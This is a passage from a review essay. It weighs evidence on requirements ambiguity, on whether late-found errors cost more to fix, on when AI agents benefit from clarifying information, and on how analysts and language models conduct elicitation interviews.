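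Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone on a project interpret all its ambiguities the same way. Four harmless cases are too few to support this. Even if half of all such ambiguities did harm, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four were harmless. The evidence also depends on the engineers' memories of whether an ambiguity they hadn't noticed had caused trouble. Ribeiro also describes the company as taking requirements work seriously, so other companies may do worse.

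However, Ribeiro and Berry were trying to prove the earlier studies wrong and chose the ambiguities that seemed most dangerous. Berry had also co-written the handbook on avoiding ambiguity, so he had no obvious reason to understate the problem.

### Experiments on reading requirements

People make more errors in experiments. Frattini and colleagues gave 25 participants from industry and universities four one-sentence requirements and asked them to draw a diagram of the things each sentence mentioned and the links between them. One sentence was clear, one used the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun, and one had both defects. In one of their examples, a data processing unit stores telemetric data for scientific evaluation, and "it" has to comply with principles of data storage. Grammatically, "it" could be the unit, the data or the evaluation.

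Guidelines for writing requirements advise against the passive voice and ambiguous pronouns. To compare their effects, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to make 6,000 predictions for each type of sentence. The table shows how often the model predicted fewer or more errors for a defective sentence than for a clear one. In the remaining predictions, the number was the same.

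| Error in the diagram | Passive voice: fewer / more | Ambiguous pronoun: fewer / more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link | 10.5% / 11.5% | 5.2% / 44.6% |
| Missing link | 25.0% / 45.0% | 20.2% / 51.2% |
| Missing thing | 29.6% / 32.5% | 24.7% / 40.1% |
| Superfluous thing | 26.6% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 33.3% |

The passive voice made almost no difference to the number of wrong links, but the ambiguous pronoun often increased it. Wrong links are worrying because a diagram that contains one can look complete. Frattini and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kamsties and colleagues in which students misinterpreted 20 to 37 percent of ambiguous pronouns.

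The passive voice did seem to make people miss links somewhat more often, but the evidence has weakened. The original experiment, with 15 students, found a statistically significant effect. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) describes a later analysis of the same data that accounted for more possible causes. In that analysis, the passive voice led to more missing links in about 34 percent of cases, fewer in 17 percent and the same number in 48 percent.

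In *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017) gave 41 students 45 minutes to write tests for a system from its specification, without allowing them to ask questions. About half of the students received a version with two false statements. One was obviously wrong because it called for an error message when the data was complete and valid. The other, which was harder to spot, replaced a manual check by staff with an automatic one.

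Of the students who received the obvious error, 80 percent noticed it but only 47 percent wrote a correct test, so about a third noticed the error and still did not correct it. None of the students who received the subtle error noticed it, and all of them wrote a test for the wrong behaviour, even those who had just heard the correct procedure in a briefing.

These statements were wrong rather than ambiguous, but the results differ much as noticed and unnoticed misreadings do. Permission to ask questions might have helped with the first error, and some students tried to ask despite the rule. Permission probably would not have helped with the second error.

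Both experiments measure errors in a single step of the work. In a real project, a colleague might catch the wrong link or the wrong test before it does any damage, so the error rates don't directly measure harm. Many of the participants were students, including everyone in the second experiment.

### What practitioners believe

People who work with requirements rate ambiguity as a much bigger problem than the project studies suggest. The NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") surveys ask companies about problems in their requirements process. Gentili and Falessi (2025), in *Practitioners' perceptions on requirements smells*, asked more specifically about defects in the written requirements. They interviewed ten experienced employees of the Italian branch of the defence company MBDA, then surveyed its software engineering staff and received 58 usable answers.

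Eight of the ten interviewees named ambiguity among the three most severe defects, and seven named it among the three most frequent. Survey respondents divided 100 points among ten kinds of defect. Ambiguity came first for both severity and frequency, although its lead over untestable requirements in severity could be due to chance. Incomplete requirements came second for frequency.

One interviewee described requirements that said a computing task should run "fast" but gave no time limit. The software might pass its tests and then fail in use, because the testers had assumed a different speed from the one the system needed. The same kind of vagueness caused the one issue that De Bruijn and Dekkers attributed to ambiguity.

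Opinions like these can show which problems people encounter and where they want improvements, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. The contractor in the failed project also believed that ambiguity had caused many of the issues, but the analysis did not support this. Respondents also can't report a misreading they never discovered.

The survey and the project studies may both be right, however, because an ambiguous requirement takes up people's time even if they resolve it before anyone writes code. The MBDA interviewees suggested counting requests for clarification as one measure of the effects of bad requirements. Respondents who call ambiguity severe may partly be thinking of the effort it takes to clear it up.

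The interviews also suggest that the same gap in a requirement can hurt one person and help another. One interviewee warned that if a requirement leaves out details early on, the architect may choose a design that can't accommodate them later. Another liked abstract requirements because they left room to choose the best technical solution.

### Does this mean that an agent can guess?

The project studies measure the damage that remained after people had talked to one another. An agent that receives one line of text and starts work has had no such conversations, so the studies don't show that it can simply guess. Only one in 40 serious issues came from ambiguity in the unclear specification De Bruijn and Dekkers studied, but the contractor knew from the start that it was unclear and organized workshops to deal with it. Ribeiro's teams discussed their requirements continually. Such discussion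 seems to be normal practice. Mund and colleagues also surveyed staff at a large company based in Germany about 31 projects. People learned about the requirements from meetings or workshops in 94 percent of these projects and from personal conversations in 87 percent, but from a written specification in only 74 percent.

None of the researchers compared these projects with similar ones in which nobody could ask, so we can't tell how much harm the discussions prevented. The three outside professionals disagreed about 66 of the 102 requirements, which gives some idea of how differently people read a specification without knowing the project. However, they were looking for disagreements, and a later check suggested that at least one of these was not real. Discussion also can't be the whole explanation, because the test team had little contact with the developers and worked from the original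 document, yet the two groups rarely disagreed about what a requirement meant.

Shared knowledge may explain some of this agreement. In Ribeiro's four cases, nobody noticed the ambiguity, so nobody could have asked about it. The teams understood the requirements correctly because they knew how the business worked, partly from earlier discussions. An agent with access to the company's policies and records of similar jobs might also guess correctly without seeing a second meaning. An agent that has never worked for the company has much less reason to trust its first interpretation of "old customer accounts".

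De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that ambiguity may do more harm in a document that people consider good. An obviously unclear specification prompts questions, while one that seems clear can give people false confidence. They did not test this idea, but it fits what is known about unnoticed misreadings. It is also relevant to short instructions such as the manager's, which don't seem to need clarifying.

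The studies give a good reason not to ask about every ambiguous phrase. If the three professionals' rate of disagreement held for the whole specification, about 180 of its 279 requirements were open to different readings. An agent that asked about each one would take up much of the customer's time, mostly over differences that would never have mattered. It also shouldn't ask whenever a sentence breaks a rule of good writing, because the passive voice and ambiguous pronouns break similar rules but have very different effects. The agent needs some idea of whether the possible readings would lead to different results and whether the principal would mind.

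The damage also depends on whether anyone will check the work before it takes effect. De Bruijn and Dekkers analysed issues from acceptance tests, when the developers could still correct mistakes before the customer relied on the software. An agent that changes a live database may have no such check.

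## Does a misunderstanding cost more the later it is found?

Software engineers have taught for decades that the effort needed to fix an error grows sharply the longer it stays in a system, a claim researchers call the delayed issue effect. If it is true, an analyst should settle what a requirement means before anyone builds from it, and an agent should ask about even fairly small doubts at the start of a job. The best-known figures show up to a hundredfold increase, but they come from large projects of the 1970s. The largest recent study found no consistent increase, although it covered mostly small projects and had no data from after delivery.

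### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm of the aerospace company TRW first reported in 1976 that errors cost more to correct the later they are found, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the effect famous. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) presents the main chart again. It combines data from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs, and plots the relative cost of correcting an error against the phase in which it is found, from requirements through design, coding and testing to operation. The cost rises about a hundredfold for large projects and much less for smaller ones, which the chart shows separately.

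Boehm's explanation is that later work builds on earlier mistakes. A team that finds an error while writing the requirements only has to change the text. If it finds the same error after coding, it also has to rework the design, code, documentation and training material, and then test them again.

Boehm thought that the problems in requirements were more often ambiguities than simple omissions or errors. De Bruijn and Dekkers later found the opposite in the failed project they studied. The ambiguities that worried Boehm look definitive but allow conflicting interpretations, which people discover only much later. He recommended checking early whether each requirement could be tested. "Real-time response to status queries" fails this check, as would the "reasonable time frame" in the failed project. A response within 2 seconds for one type of query and 10 seconds for another passes.

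By 2001 Boehm had qualified the rule. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) write that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as during requirements and design. They added "often" partly because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. Even in large critical systems, a good architecture could lower the ratio considerably by confining most fixes to small, separate modules, as in their example of a system with a million lines of code.

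NASA engineers and their contractors estimated even larger numbers for spacecraft. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) sets the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit and estimates the cost of fixing the same error later.

| Phase in which the team finds the error | Cost of fixing it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
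| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing or build | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operations | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The estimates come from three methods, one of which involved a hypothetical project. All of them assume a system that combines hardware and software, similar to a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. The estimates are also very imprecise. For errors found in operation, the highest is more than 50 times the lowest.

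### Which evidence can still be examined?

*Are delayed issues harder to resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the effect back to Boehm's 1981 book or his related papers. It found nine sources with data from real projects, including the NASA study and the four sources behind Boehm's chart. Nobody can reanalyse the chart, because the original papers don't give the individual data points. It isn't clear whether two of those papers measured working time or money.

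The individual data points behind later results are also unavailable, whether or not those results show that fixing errors late costs much more. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that errors in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not supply the data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, the average time to fix certain noncritical defects rose only from 1.2 hours early in a project to 1.5 hours late. Hughes Aircraft's tables, which cover more than 66,000 defects, suggest that the effort to fix a defect doesn't always rise from one phase to the next, but parts of the tables are illegible.

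Menzies and colleagues also checked nine earlier sources that the NASA paper cites for its claim that costs escalate. Only Boehm's book used real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. NASA's own estimates may still be sound, but their agreement with this earlier work adds little support.

Many people still believe in the effect. Menzies and colleagues surveyed professional developers about eleven rules of software development. The developers agreed most strongly that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production, though only 16 people rated that rule. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a review of their study, Wilson (2021) admits to teaching the rising cost curve for over twenty years. Wilson also checked four undergraduate textbooks and found the curve in all of them.

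### A study of 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested for the effect in data that other researchers can download. It came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed a project management method called the Team Software Process. Developers who use it time their work with an electronic stopwatch and log every defect, along with the phases in which it was introduced and removed. The researchers started with 212 projects completed between 2006 and 2014 and excluded 41 that had logged fewer than 30 defects. The remaining 171 included banking systems, web portals and medical devices, and most were in the United States or Mexico.

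These were mostly small projects. The paper's summary table lists a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days, although another passage gives seven people and 46 days. In the 117 projects that recorded the size of their code, the median was about 4,200 new or changed lines.

The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the total working time spent on a task, such as a review or a test, by the number of defects logged for that task. For example, if three people each spend 30 minutes reviewing a design and they find six defects in total, the review takes 90 minutes of work, or 15 minutes per defect. The developers had also recorded how long each defect took to find and fix, but those figures left out time spent in meetings and running tests.

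This method can overstate the cost when a long test reveals only one or two defects. It also assigns every defect in a task an equal share of the time. If one of the six defects was a misunderstanding that took an hour to sort out and the others were typing errors, each would still count as 15 minutes.

The table shows results for errors that developers introduced while working on the requirements. In a review, the author checks the work alone, and in an inspection, a group checks it. One error in ten took at least as long as the figure in the last column.

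| Phase in which the team removed the error | Median time (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements inspection | 12 | 40 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The time didn't rise until integration test, when developers combine their code with other people's. The median error took about two and a half times as long at that stage as at requirements review, and almost twice as long at system test.

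The researchers' statistical ranking nevertheless put all eight phases in the same group. Two phases were ranked separately only if there was 99 percent confidence that they differed and the difference was not small. Roughly, an error picked at random from the slower phase had to take longer than one from the faster phase at least 60 percent of the time. The ranking showed only one difference among errors introduced at other stages. Planning errors took 24 minutes at unit test, compared with 8 at requirements review.

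Fix times could still differ between phases even though the study found no clear difference. They varied a great deal, especially at system test, where the middle half of the values spanned 108 minutes. Some groups may have contained little more than 30 errors, the minimum for inclusion. The study's definition of the effect was also demanding, because the time in a late phase had to exceed the sum of the times in all earlier phases. For requirements errors, the medians before integration test add up to 67 minutes, so 33 minutes is far too low to qualify. The study is strong evidence against a fortyfold or hundredfold increase in projects like these, but it is compatible with a doubling or tripling.

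All the projects used the Team Software Process, and two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that promotes it. Menzies and colleagues argue that the process mainly records what a team does and doesn't change the work enough to eliminate a widespread problem. But they also describe it as designed primarily to reduce risk. It requires developers to check their own work before others inspect it, and the teams removed 44 percent of defects before they started coding.

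Many of the defects were also minor. The researchers counted anything that someone had to correct after finishing a piece of work, even a typing error, and did not take severity into account. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Boehm and Basili estimate that about 80 percent of avoidable rework comes from 20 percent of defects. If so, the time it takes to fix a typical defect is a poor guide to how much a project loses to its worst ones.

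The data stop at acceptance testing, when users try the software before they accept it. The researchers reply that Boehm's chart already shows a large increase before delivery, which their data should also show if it existed. This is a good argument against the chart, but it doesn't address misunderstandings that only the customer can recognize. These may well be found when the customer first tries the software, but the table omits requirements errors removed at acceptance test because there were fewer than 30 of them.

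Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may be a relic of the days of punch cards, that it may appear only in some projects or in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods may have made old decisions easier to change. They accept that early mistakes in something like the basic design of an aircraft carrier may still be too expensive to correct. They looked for the effect in particular kinds of project, but the two largest groups contained only 17 and 12 projects, too few for a reliable test.

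Another public dataset does show an increase, though a modest one. Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, describe a collection with 35,367 defect records from teams that used the same method. It comes from the same repository as the 171 projects, so it isn't independent evidence. In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), Derek Jones plotted 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project in the collection. The fitted curves have the form

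fix time ∝ √(number of phases between the mistake and its discovery)

On this curve, an error found after four phases takes twice as long to fix as one found after a single phase. Jones had to decide how to group some of the phases and treated them all as equally far apart. A better model might change the shape of the curve, but Jones doubts it would remove the upward trend.

Jones also points out that finding errors early takes effort. For example, people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try a program that runs. An easy fix at the start therefore doesn't guarantee less work overall, because finding the error early may take more effort than repairing it later.

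### Giving an agent the missing information late

A software project goes through its phases over weeks or months, but an agent may finish a job in a few dozen actions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent experiment with agents in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They withheld a piece of information and then supplied it at different points in the agent's work.

They used 84 incomplete task descriptions from the collection by Pu and colleagues, each missing information about the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas (36 descriptions) tests how well agents use software tools, TheAgentCompany (30) consists of office tasks in a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro (18) consists of repairs to real software. Three models attempted all the tasks, and a fourth attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

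Each model worked under seven conditions. In one it had complete instructions from the start, in another it never received the missing information, and in the other five it received that information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the run. The information arrived in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." To time this message, the researchers first measured how many actions the same model needed on average with complete instructions. If it needed ten, the 50 percent message came at the fifth action. The agents could not ask questions. With three attempts under each condition, the experiment took more than 6,000 runs.

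The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of its three attempts. Each unit in the sample is one task paired with one model.

| Benchmark and missing information | Complete from start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 18 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 28 |
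| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 31 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30 percent most of the benefit had gone, and by 70 percent it had disappeared. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet and wanted a CSV file, but the models assumed JSON. When the message came at 10 percent, the agent produced a CSV file from the outset. At 50 percent, two of three models had to discard three to five actions and start again. At 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

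Success with input information declined more slowly, from 0.46 when it came 10 percent of the way through the run to 0.32 at 70 percent. Gulati and colleagues think this is because agents can find some inputs without help. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database. But input information also helped less at the start. It raised success by 0.13 at 10 percent and by only 0.03 at 30 percent, so it lost about three quarters of its benefit, as goal information did. The researchers recommend settling the goal within the first few actions and asking about inputs within the first half of the run. These figures only weakly support treating the two differently.

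On SWE-Bench Pro, late information was still useful. Agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through a run had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. This does not fit the claim in the paper's abstract that deferring any type of clarification past the middle of a run "degrades performance below never asking at all". The evidence for such harm is weak even on MCP-Atlas. Agents given input information at 90 percent succeeded less often than those never given it (0.25 against 0.33), but the difference is only about two of the 28 pairs. In discussing constraints, the researchers conclude that neither MCP-Atlas nor SWE-Bench Pro shows late information lowering success below the baseline.

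The benchmarks may differ because of how much an agent can still change. A program usually remains editable until the agent submits it, while MCP-Atlas tasks are short and typically have one correct approach. The experiment's design also explains part of the difference. Some of the repair tasks took an informed agent only one action, so all five messages arrived at that first action, including those meant to arrive late.

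TheAgentCompany provides little evidence on this question because its tasks were too hard for these models. Even with complete instructions, success was at most 0.29, and goal information made no reliable difference at any point.

The samples are all small. On MCP-Atlas, the fall in success from 0.78 to 0.39 means 7 successful pairs instead of 14, and several of the pairs involve the same task. In a few cases, agents that received the information late did better than those that had it from the start, which the researchers attribute mostly to chance. They also looked for the latest point at which information improved success by a statistically significant amount. For missing goals and constraints, they found one at 30 percent of the run, but only in tasks where the gap had made agents fail every time. They found none for missing inputs or context.

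Delay can waste work even when the agent eventually succeeds. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the missing information arrived and an agent with complete instructions did not. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share of actions taken before the information arrived rose from zero when it came 10 percent of the way through to 21.7 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4 to 52.9 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents often recovered, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits, because an agent may learn something useful from an action counted as wasted, such as searching a database for the right table.

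### When the models asked for themselves

In a further 300 sessions, the researchers let three models decide when to ask. Each model worked through 100 sessions based on seven of the office tasks, and a simulated user supplied the missing information whenever the model asked for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run |
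| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Gulati and colleagues call these sessions unscripted, but the prompt included a warning that the task might be missing critical information and an instruction to use the question tool to get it. Gemini 3 Flash still never asked. Without such a strong hint, the other two models might have asked less often.

When the models did ask, about 72 percent of their first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the run. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, that would be too late for a question about the goal. But these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal early had not helped, so it isn't clear that the models lost anything by waiting.

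GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded less often. It asked up to five in a session, usually specific ones, such as whether "Q1" meant the first quarter of the fiscal or the calendar year, and succeeded in 3 percent of its sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never asked more than one question in a session, usually a broader one, and succeeded in 11 percent. The researchers wonder whether the quality of questions matters more than the number, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

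### What makes delay expensive

Gulati and colleagues explain the falling value of information with a simple model. VOI_d(t) is the value of learning a missing fact *d* at time *t*, and VOI_d(0) is its value at the start. C_d(t) stands for commitment, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the agent's work already depends on the missing fact. The model then sets an upper limit:

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) · (1 − C_d(t))

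Late information is worth at most its original value multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on a guess. Suppose that knowing from the start what the manager means by "old" would raise the chance of a correct result from 0.4 to 0.8, so the information is worth 0.4. If half the work already depends on a guess when the manager explains, the explanation can add at most 0.2, raising the chance to no more than 0.6.

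The real benefit may be smaller, because the agent also has to reconcile its earlier work with what it has just learned. In one office task, the agents found out halfway through that all the figures in a budget report should be in thousands. They sometimes introduced rounding or formatting errors when converting their existing figures, and the report then scored lower than if nobody had told them.

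Gulati and colleagues define commitment as the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If the first action depends on it, that fraction is already 1, and the formula gives the information no value from then on. The model makes more sense if commitment is a share of the whole job. The researchers didn't measure commitment directly, so their results test only the general prediction that some kinds of information lose value faster than others.

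The formula also assumes that an agent can't undo its actions. If undoing them is easy, late information can be worth more than the formula predicts. On SWE-Bench Pro, knowing the goal from the start raised success by 0.37, and learning it 90 percent of the way through still raised it by 0.25, about two thirds as much. The one-action tasks account for some of this, but we would also expect it if agents can rewrite their code.

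Delay therefore makes a misunderstanding harder to fix when the agent does more work that depends on it, or takes an action that it can't reverse. This also helps explain the software evidence, because in a small program, or a large one with well-separated modules, less work depends on any one requirement and a late correction means less rework. An action can be hard to reverse even if the error itself is trivial. In a discussion below the Shape of Code post, Jones gives the example of faulty software in a device without a suitable outside connection. Changing the code may be easy, but customers have to send the device back or somebody has to visit them.

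The agent with the customer accounts could spend an hour checking the backups and listing when each customer last logged in. None of this depends on what "old" means, so the manager's answer would be just as useful afterward. If the agent spent the hour archiving idle accounts instead, a correction would mean restoring them and dealing with any customers who had tried to log in meanwhile. If it was deleting them, it could destroy more records that the manager wanted to keep with every minute that passed before the correction.

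An agent that knows it has a question can do the independent and reversible work first, so it loses little by waiting for the answer. How much it would lose by waiting also affects whether the question is worth asking. The agent can't plan this way around a misreading it hasn't noticed.

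## What do elicitation interviews show about asking well?

An agent that decides to ask still has to choose what to ask about, in what order, and when to stop. Analysts face the same choices in every interview. The experiments suggest that both analysts and language models learn more when they follow a prepared structure than when they improvise. Most of the evidence on models, though, comes from simulated users, which are language models that play the customer.

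### Interviews compared with other techniques

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) combined the results of earlier experiments in a systematic review, *Effectiveness of requirements elicitation techniques*. They concluded that interviews are among the most effective techniques, especially structured interviews, in which the analyst prepares the questions beforehand. Several well-known alternatives tended to do worse, including card sorting, in which the customer arranges labelled cards into groups, and thinking aloud, in which the customer comments on a task while doing it.

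Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, found 564 publications and took data from 26. These contained 30 studies, which tested 43 techniques and used 50 measures of success. The researchers could not pool the results with meta-analysis, the usual statistical method, which is unsurprising given so few studies across so many techniques and measures. They used a looser form of comparison to draw 17 conclusions from 100 results.

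The experiments mostly measured how much information each technique produced. *In Search of Requirements Analyst Characteristics that Influence Requirements Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2012) describes several of them. In two, the people answering were geology and medical students, and the researchers counted their statements and timed the sessions. Others counted requirements, or rules for an expert system. These counts don't show whether anyone built better software with the answers. In another experiment, 20 analysts and students were more effective with a partly structured interview than with an open one, in which the analyst has no prepared questions.

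The evidence for interviews is wide-ranging but limited. It supports asking people directly and preparing the questions, but it doesn't show how much better interviews are than other methods.

### What analysts miss while they talk

An analyst has to listen, take notes and think of the next question at the same time. In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) measured how much analysts miss while doing all three. They paired 42 students, at one university in the United States and one in Australia, as analysts and customers. The customers had a week to think of a phone app that someone could build for $30,000. The analysts interviewed them for up to half an hour, without prepared questions, and then wrote a list of requirements.

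Each analyst later listened to the recording and stopped it wherever the customer had said something unclear. The analysts noted whether they had asked about it at the time or only now wished they had. A student who had played the customer in another interview listened to the same recording and wrote down the questions they would have asked.

The analysts noticed 32 percent of the ambiguities during the interview. The other 68 percent emerged only when someone listened to the recording. The analyst alone found 26 percent of the total this way, the outside reviewer alone found 37 percent, and both found 5 percent, so the two listeners mostly noticed different ambiguities.

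This doesn't mean that the analysts misunderstood two thirds of what they heard, because the instructions defined an ambiguity as any remark about which the listener would have asked a question, including "Can you discuss in more detail?" People who have been told to stop a recording and write down questions will think of some that hardly matter. The researchers did not ask the customers the extra questions, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed the requirements.

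The share of ambiguities that only the analyst noticed, and noticed during the interview, was 35 percent at the American university and 8 percent at the Australian one. Spoletini and colleagues think the American students may have noticed more because their training emphasized ambiguity more. If so, analysts can learn to catch more ambiguities during the interview. But the American students also received marks for the exercise, which may have made them try harder.

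Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2017) had earlier tried the idea on ten student interviews, with a researcher and a professional analyst as reviewers. Of the 82 ambiguities identified, the reviewers found 46 percent that the students had not asked about. In one case a customer said, "I can do quick text as well," and the student never asked what quick text was. But the students had asked about another 28 percent that neither reviewer marked as unclear, even though the reviewers had more experience.

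Reviewing the interviews took two to three times as long as conducting them, but an agent can reread a conversation in seconds. It could also have a second model read the conversation, though a model with similar training may overlook the same things.

### Experience and knowledge of the field

Experiments have not clearly shown that experienced analysts ask better questions. Aranda and colleagues report that experienced analysts did 3 percent better than novices in one earlier experiment and 17 percent better in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a third experiment, with 54 professionals, years of experience had no effect on the number, breadth or depth of the requirements they gathered.

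In one experiment, 12 master's students who already worked in computing each interviewed a researcher for 20 minutes about a control system for a battery recycling plant. The researchers had a full description of the problem and checked how much of it each student brought up in the interview and included in a report afterward. More experienced students brought up slightly less. Familiarity with the field made no difference to how much students brought up, but those who knew the field wrote less complete reports. Students with formal training in computing wrote more complete reports.

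Aranda and colleagues suspect that confidence in one's own experience can do harm. This is plausible, because somebody who thinks they know how such a plant works has less reason to ask, but the experiment is far too small to confirm it, with complete data for only ten of the interviews and seven of the reports. The earlier experiments were also small, and a 17 percent advantage would be worth having if it were real. Those experiments also measured experience by years in the job, which may be a poor guide to how well somebody asks questions.

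Ferrari and colleagues noticed that many of their students, who were novice interviewers, didn't sufficiently question what customers told them, perhaps because nobody was going to grade the interviews.

### How analysts decide that they know enough

An interview could almost always continue, so the analyst needs a way to decide when to end it, which psychologists call a stopping rule. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, describe four that people may use without being aware of it. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, include a fifth from later research. The last column applies these rules to the agent with the customer accounts.

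| Stopping rule | A person stops when | The agent would stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | every item on a list has an answer | it knows what "old" and "remove" mean and what to do with unpaid balances |
| Magnitude threshold | there seems to be enough information | it feels sure enough to begin |
| Difference threshold | the latest answer added little | the manager's last reply told it almost nothing new |
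| Representational stability | their picture of the problem has stopped changing | its plan has stayed the same through several replies |
| Single criterion | they have settled one chosen point | it knows whether to archive or delete |

Pitts and Browne asked practising analysts to gather requirements for an online grocery shop. The same person played the user every time and read prepared answers from cards, so differences in the results came from the analysts' questions. The analysts thought aloud as they worked and filled in a questionnaire, from which the researchers identified the rule each had used.

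After the analysts finished, the researchers randomly assigned them one of two sets of prompts and had them reconsider the task. One set was "who, what, why, where, when and how". The other encouraged them to think about causes and analogies, build scenarios, give examples and look for counterarguments. According to the paper's abstract, analysts stopped too soon, and the second set of prompts reduced that risk. But this is weak evidence for the prompts because, according to the results section, the researchers had not finished their analysis.

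*Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004) later reported results for 54 analysts. Some stopping rules led to more requirements, and more complete ones, than others. Analysts' experience influenced which rule they used but not how much they found.

Other research gives some idea of when people use each rule, though not in interviews. Gerhart and Windsor repeated an earlier experiment in which students searched the web for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield. For the television and the job, about half of the 124 students stopped when they had completed a mental list. For the map, only 6 percent did, and 57 percent stopped when they felt they had enough. The people who sorted the students' explanations into rules often disagreed at first, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But it makes sense that people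 have no list ready for an unfamiliar task, where they are most likely to overlook something.

Lists may also lead people to gather more information. Pennington and Kelton (2016), in *How much is enough?*, surveyed 91 private investors about how they research a company. Those who worked toward a fixed amount or list of information reported gathering more than those who stopped when their view of the company settled. These results are self-reported, and researching shares differs from interviewing a customer.

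A stable plan can also rest on a misunderstanding, so an agent should not stop asking just because its plan has stopped changing. When the analyst misunderstood the mother who wanted a baby swing that could change, his picture of the swing stayed stable. An unnoticed misreading produces no surprises until something contradicts it, so a rule based on surprise ends the questions too early. A list that included movement would at least have made him ask how the swing should move.

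### Language models as interviewers

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as interviewers in 101 cases, each about a website that a customer wanted. The model received a description of about 22 words, such as a request for a site that searches for stocks and generates reports. The researchers had removed an average of about six details per website from a fuller description, and the model had to recover them. These hidden requirements concerned how people use the site, what it contains and how it looks.

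The model could ask one question at a time for up to 20 turns and could end the interview at any time. A simulated user played the customer. It had access to the hidden requirements but revealed one only when a question touched on it. To check how realistic the simulated user was, the researchers gave it the questions from 33 interviews with people. In 8 percent of the relevant cases it revealed something the person had not, and in 13 percent it failed to reveal something the person had.

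The table shows the results when the models asked immediately and when they first reasoned step by step.

| Model | Turns, asking immediately | Hidden requirements found | Turns, reasoning first | Hidden requirements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 8.1 | 11% |
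| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 4.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 6.9 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 5.9 | 7% |

The best model found about two of the six hidden requirements in a typical case. The models tested date from 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones may do better. None had guidance on interviewing beyond a shared prompt.

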